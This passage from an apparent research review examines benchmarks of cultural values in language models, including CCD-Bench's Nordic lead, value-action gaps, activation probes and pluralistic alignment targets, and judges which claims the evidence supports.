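Those errors could be large. The main scoring method found no value in almost half of the free answers, so no configuration met the researchers' requirements for a firm conclusion. A second method agreed with it on the leading value in only 31 percent of texts. Averaging over thousands of answers removes most random mistakes, but it doesn't help if the software detects some values more readily than others. The low correlations therefore mean that nobody can assume models express the same values in their writing as in their choices, but they don't prove that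 the values differ.

The top values changed with the task. Conformity and benevolence ranked highest in ratings, self-direction and conformity in choices, and benevolence and security in free answers. Self-direction and conformity are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle of values, so a person would rarely rank both highest.

In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to an answer about personal growth and building a support network. In direct comparisons, it consistently chose a different answer. When it wrote its own, it recommended consulting a divorce lawyer and gathering resources to regain control. The answers are compatible, since a sensible friend might suggest all of them, but a researcher who saw only one would form a different impression of the model's priorities depending on which one it was.

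All 17 model configurations that met the requirements for this comparison strongly preferred their own answers to the listed ones. The median score was 0.790 on a scale from −1 (always the listed answer) to 1 (always its own). A choice that changed with the order of the answers counted as zero, so the typical model must have picked its own answer in both orders at least 79 percent of the time. This may be because the models had to say what should be done and why, while many of the listed answers give only an action. The answer a model prefers from a list of ten may be one it would never have given on its own.

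In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) compared the values that seven models claimed with the actions they selected. They asked each model whether it agreed with each of 56 values in 132 settings, such as work in India or religion in the United States. For each value and setting, the model then chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. A language model wrote all 14,784 actions.

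The researchers describe the gap between values and actions as substantial. Their main measure, the F1 score, ranged from 0.179 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 is a perfect match. But this score measures only how well the rejections match, and models rejected few values. The researchers note that random answers would score about 0.3. Across all answers, the stated value and the chosen action disagreed in only 14 to 19 percent of cases.

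Simple agreement flatters the models, because two unrelated sets of mostly positive answers would often match too. A rough calculation from the published figures gives the level expected by chance:

| Model | Value and action match | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | About 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | About 78% |

GPT-4o mini's stated values therefore say something about its choice of action, while those of the older model say almost nothing.

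Some of the mismatches are also debatable. In one, a model disagreed with "social power" at work in India but chose an action in which a person makes decisions for the team, delegates effectively and keeps everyone on schedule. Shen and colleagues count this as a gap, but most people would call the action ordinary management.

Didenko and colleagues mention two weaker links. Kovač and colleagues found correlations below 0.3 between the values their models expressed and the models' behavior in a donation task. In a study of methods for inferring values, the inferred values correlated at only about 0.1 to 0.3 with the models' own ratings of matching actions, and some correlations were negative or not significant.

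A model may choose the expected action for unexpected reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined whether models follow an organisation's policies when they make decisions for it. In one field, models made similarly accurate decisions even though they differed greatly in how closely they followed the intended reasoning. Similarly, one model may recommend a team discussion because it gives weight to equality, and another because discussion reduces the risk of complaints. The two models would make different recommendations if a discussion were likely to cause complaints.

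### Evidence from inside the models

The best case that a model's choices reflect more than a surface habit comes from Didenko and colleagues' study of internal activations. If a preference for secular or emancipative answers runs deeper, it should be detectable in those activations. The researchers examined four open models, with a fifth as a control, on 120 GYROval dilemmas on which the models tended to disagree.

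The first test was whether a simple classifier, known as a probe, could tell from the activations which end of the axis a model's answer favoured. A probe can score well just by always guessing the more common answer, so the useful figure is how far it exceeds that baseline:

| Model | Emancipative axis: probe | Baseline | Secular axis: probe | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.7% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 63.3% |
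| Qwen3 8B | 68.3% | 51.7% | 71.7% | 55.0% |
| A-vibe | 78.3% | 55.0% | 71.7% | 51.7% |
| T-lite | 95.0% | 63.3% | 93.3% | 53.3% |

The probes beat the baseline every time, but the smaller margins deserve caution. Each probe had only 60 dilemmas, which gives a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, and the researchers report the best of 36 or 42 layers (the successive stages of processing). If 36 layers contained no information and were unrelated to one another, the best would still typically beat a 50 percent baseline by about 14 points. Neighbouring layers are similar, so chance would produce a smaller margin than that, but Qwen3's margins of about 17 points are still much less convincing than T-lite's 32 and 40.

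In a second, causal test, the researchers calculated the difference between a model's average activations for the two kinds of answer, then added it to the model's activations while it was answering. The choice flipped in 50 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model and axis. This is stronger evidence than the probes provide, because it shows that the activations can change the answer and aren't just correlated with it.

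Didenko and colleagues see these results as strong evidence that GYROval measures a real property of the models. But there may be a simpler explanation, because GYROval presents its options in a fixed order. Activations that mean "choose the second option" would therefore look almost the same as activations that mean "choose the emancipative option", and in either case the probes would succeed and the choices would flip. In three of the four models, the intervention worked about as well in the earliest layers as anywhere else, before the model had done much with the text. Only T-lite responded most in the middle layers, where one would more likely find something as abstract as a value.

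Swapping the two options would show whether the change in activations concerns the emancipative answer's content or its position. If the same change still favoured that answer after it moved to first place, the change would have to concern content. The 40 dilemmas on which all the models agreed could have been another check, but the researchers did not analyse activations for them.

The models also don't seem to represent the values in the same way. Among the three models whose activations can be compared directly, only one of six comparisons showed a clear similarity. That similarity was between A-vibe and T-lite on the secular axis, and they may have inherited it from a related base model. Adding T-lite's secular direction to Qwen3 flipped its choice in all nine dilemmas tested, but adding Qwen3's direction to T-lite flipped only one of nine.

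In STONIC, Chetvergov and colleagues trained similar probes on one collection of situations and tested them on another. The probes for ratings and free answers also worked on the second collection, but those for choices did slightly worse than the baseline. What predicts a choice in one collection may therefore not predict it in another.

### What the Nordic label names

Even if a model favours consultation and equality in both its own writing and its choices, the Nordic label could be wrong, because nobody has tested it on Nordic people. Many of the models also favour the Sub-Saharan African answers. The description "prefers advice based on consultation and little hierarchy" would fit both preferences and be a weaker claim.

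Models may also combine tendencies that seldom occur together in people. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o with Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, using tasks that distinguish East Asians from North Americans, in both English and Chinese. In one task, the model picks the two words that belong together from a set of three, such as "seagull", "sky" and "dog". East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky, because seagulls are found in the sky, while Americans more often pair it with the dog, because both are animals. The researchers also had related image models draw landscapes, then measured the height of the horizon and counted the added objects.

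The American models often gave the typically East Asian response. Prompts in English sometimes drew more attention to context than prompts in Chinese, the opposite of what research on people would suggest. Hu and colleagues conclude that models have a "machine culture" that doesn't correspond to any human one.

That conclusion is broader than the evidence. The study included only one developer from each country, so a difference between the models could be due to the company rather than the country. The researchers also repeated each task 100 times per condition, which gives precise results for those tasks but little evidence about others. Still, the results are a good reason not to name a model's tendencies after a region based on only one or two resemblances.

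### What would a good pattern look like?

Even a perfect measurement wouldn't show whether a model's choices should change. Designers first have to say what they would like to see instead.

An even spread of choices across GLOBE's clusters is the simplest target, but it would give Europe 40 percent of the choices and Southern Asia 10 percent, because four of the clusters are European. It would also do little for users, who usually ask a question once and would each get one culture's answer more or less at random.

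Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three better-defined ways in which a model can respect a variety of values:

- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 30 percent of people would leave the decision to the boss, so does the model 30 percent of the time.
- A steerable model adopts a particular perspective when asked. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) includes personalisation here, where the perspective is that of the individual user.
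- An Overton-pluralistic model sets out all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose it always tells the manager that some teams vote, some leave it to the boss and some let each person choose, and explains the drawbacks of each. It covers several views but gives the same reply every time. This may help to reconcile two claims. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, training models to behave as developers intend makes the values they express more uniform. *Reflections and New Directions* cites the view that such training is compatible with Overton pluralism, because long replies typically include a few perspectives.

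A fourth possibility is for the model to ask a question. The manager could answer "Does your team usually expect a say in decisions like this?" in a few seconds, and asking it may help more than listing ten options. In *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider it an open question whether a model facing a conflict of values should refuse, seek clarification or state its own position.

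The best behaviour probably depends on the request. When a user has described the workplace, the model should use that information. Someone who wants a two-line email to the boss needs a draft, perhaps with a note on how to make it more formal, rather than a survey of world cultures. A person deciding whether to leave the family business has more at stake and more reason to see the alternatives. Asking first is more important for an agent that has to book or buy something, because it can't do several incompatible things at once. Setting out every reasonable answer also requires deciding which answers are reasonable, which is no easier for a developer than it was for the designers of these tests.

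### Why forced choice cannot record these behaviours

Three models could respond differently to the manager. The first always recommends a discussion, the second explains several options, and the third asks how the team usually decides. In CCD-Bench, all three have to pick one of ten answers. If each picks the Nordic answer, their results are identical, although only the first would steer every user toward the same approach.

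If the second model still replied with several options, or the third with a question, the reply would not count as a valid choice. Such replies were rare. Of the 37,094 possible choices (17 models on 2,182 dilemmas), 36,977 were valid. The other 117 may include refusals, formatting errors and attempts at a more balanced answer, but none would count towards the selection shares.

| What a model might do for users | What a forced choice can show |
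|---|---|
| Spread its answers, evenly or like a population | The spread across dilemmas |
| Match a culture or user described in the prompt | Whether the choice fits the description |
| Set out several legitimate answers | Nothing, because only one answer counts |
| Ask before answering | Nothing, because a question is not an option |

A developer who followed Rahman and Salam's advice to have models present several options could improve a model greatly without changing its CCD-Bench results.

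Researchers could measure the last two behaviours by letting models reply freely. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) classifies replies to yes-or-no questions as "yes", "no", "both" or "other", so a balanced reply has a category of its own. For CCD-Bench, people could record which of the ten positions a reply presents fairly:

coverage = legitimate positions presented fairly / legitimate positions available

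Models shouldn't have to give all ten answers when several say nearly the same thing. Evaluators would first have to merge the similar ones, leaving perhaps three or four distinct answers to the question about working hours. Developers can then train a model to give each of these, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does with a single small model.

To test whether a model asks useful questions, researchers would need a second turn in which simulated managers reply. One could say that the team expects to be consulted, and another that the team expects a clear decision from above. If the question was useful, the model should give the two managers different advice. If it recommends a discussion to both, it isn't using the reply.

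### Which claims the evidence supports

The table applies the four steps, and the discussion of targets, to claims that a reader might take from these benchmarks.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| The 17 models picked CCD-Bench's Nordic answers more often than any other cluster's | Supported | The lead appears in every model and every domain |
| Models choose answers partly for their content | Supported | In STONIC, ratings of single answers predict later choices |
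| The Nordic lead would recur on new dilemmas | Supported with conditions | Likely if GPT-4 and o3 wrote them in the same way, unknown otherwise |
| Models lean towards self-expression and away from obedience | Supported with conditions | Different tests agree, but no people have answered GYROval's or CCD-Bench's dilemmas |
| GYROval's scores reflect something inside the models | Supported with conditions | Holds for a few small open models, and may concern option position instead of values |
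| A model that picks Nordic answers also writes Nordic-style advice | Unsupported | Nobody has tested this, and in STONIC choices and free answers agree only moderately |
| A model that picks Nordic answers will act on the same values as an agent | Unsupported | Choices change with the role, and stated values predict actions unevenly |
| Models hold Nordic values | Unsupported | The label is untested on Nordic people, and a few dimensions don't establish a whole profile |
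| A model with an even spread of choices serves users better | Unsupported | Each user may still get one culture's answer at random |
| Models can't set out several legitimate answers | Unsupported | A forced choice doesn't let them try |
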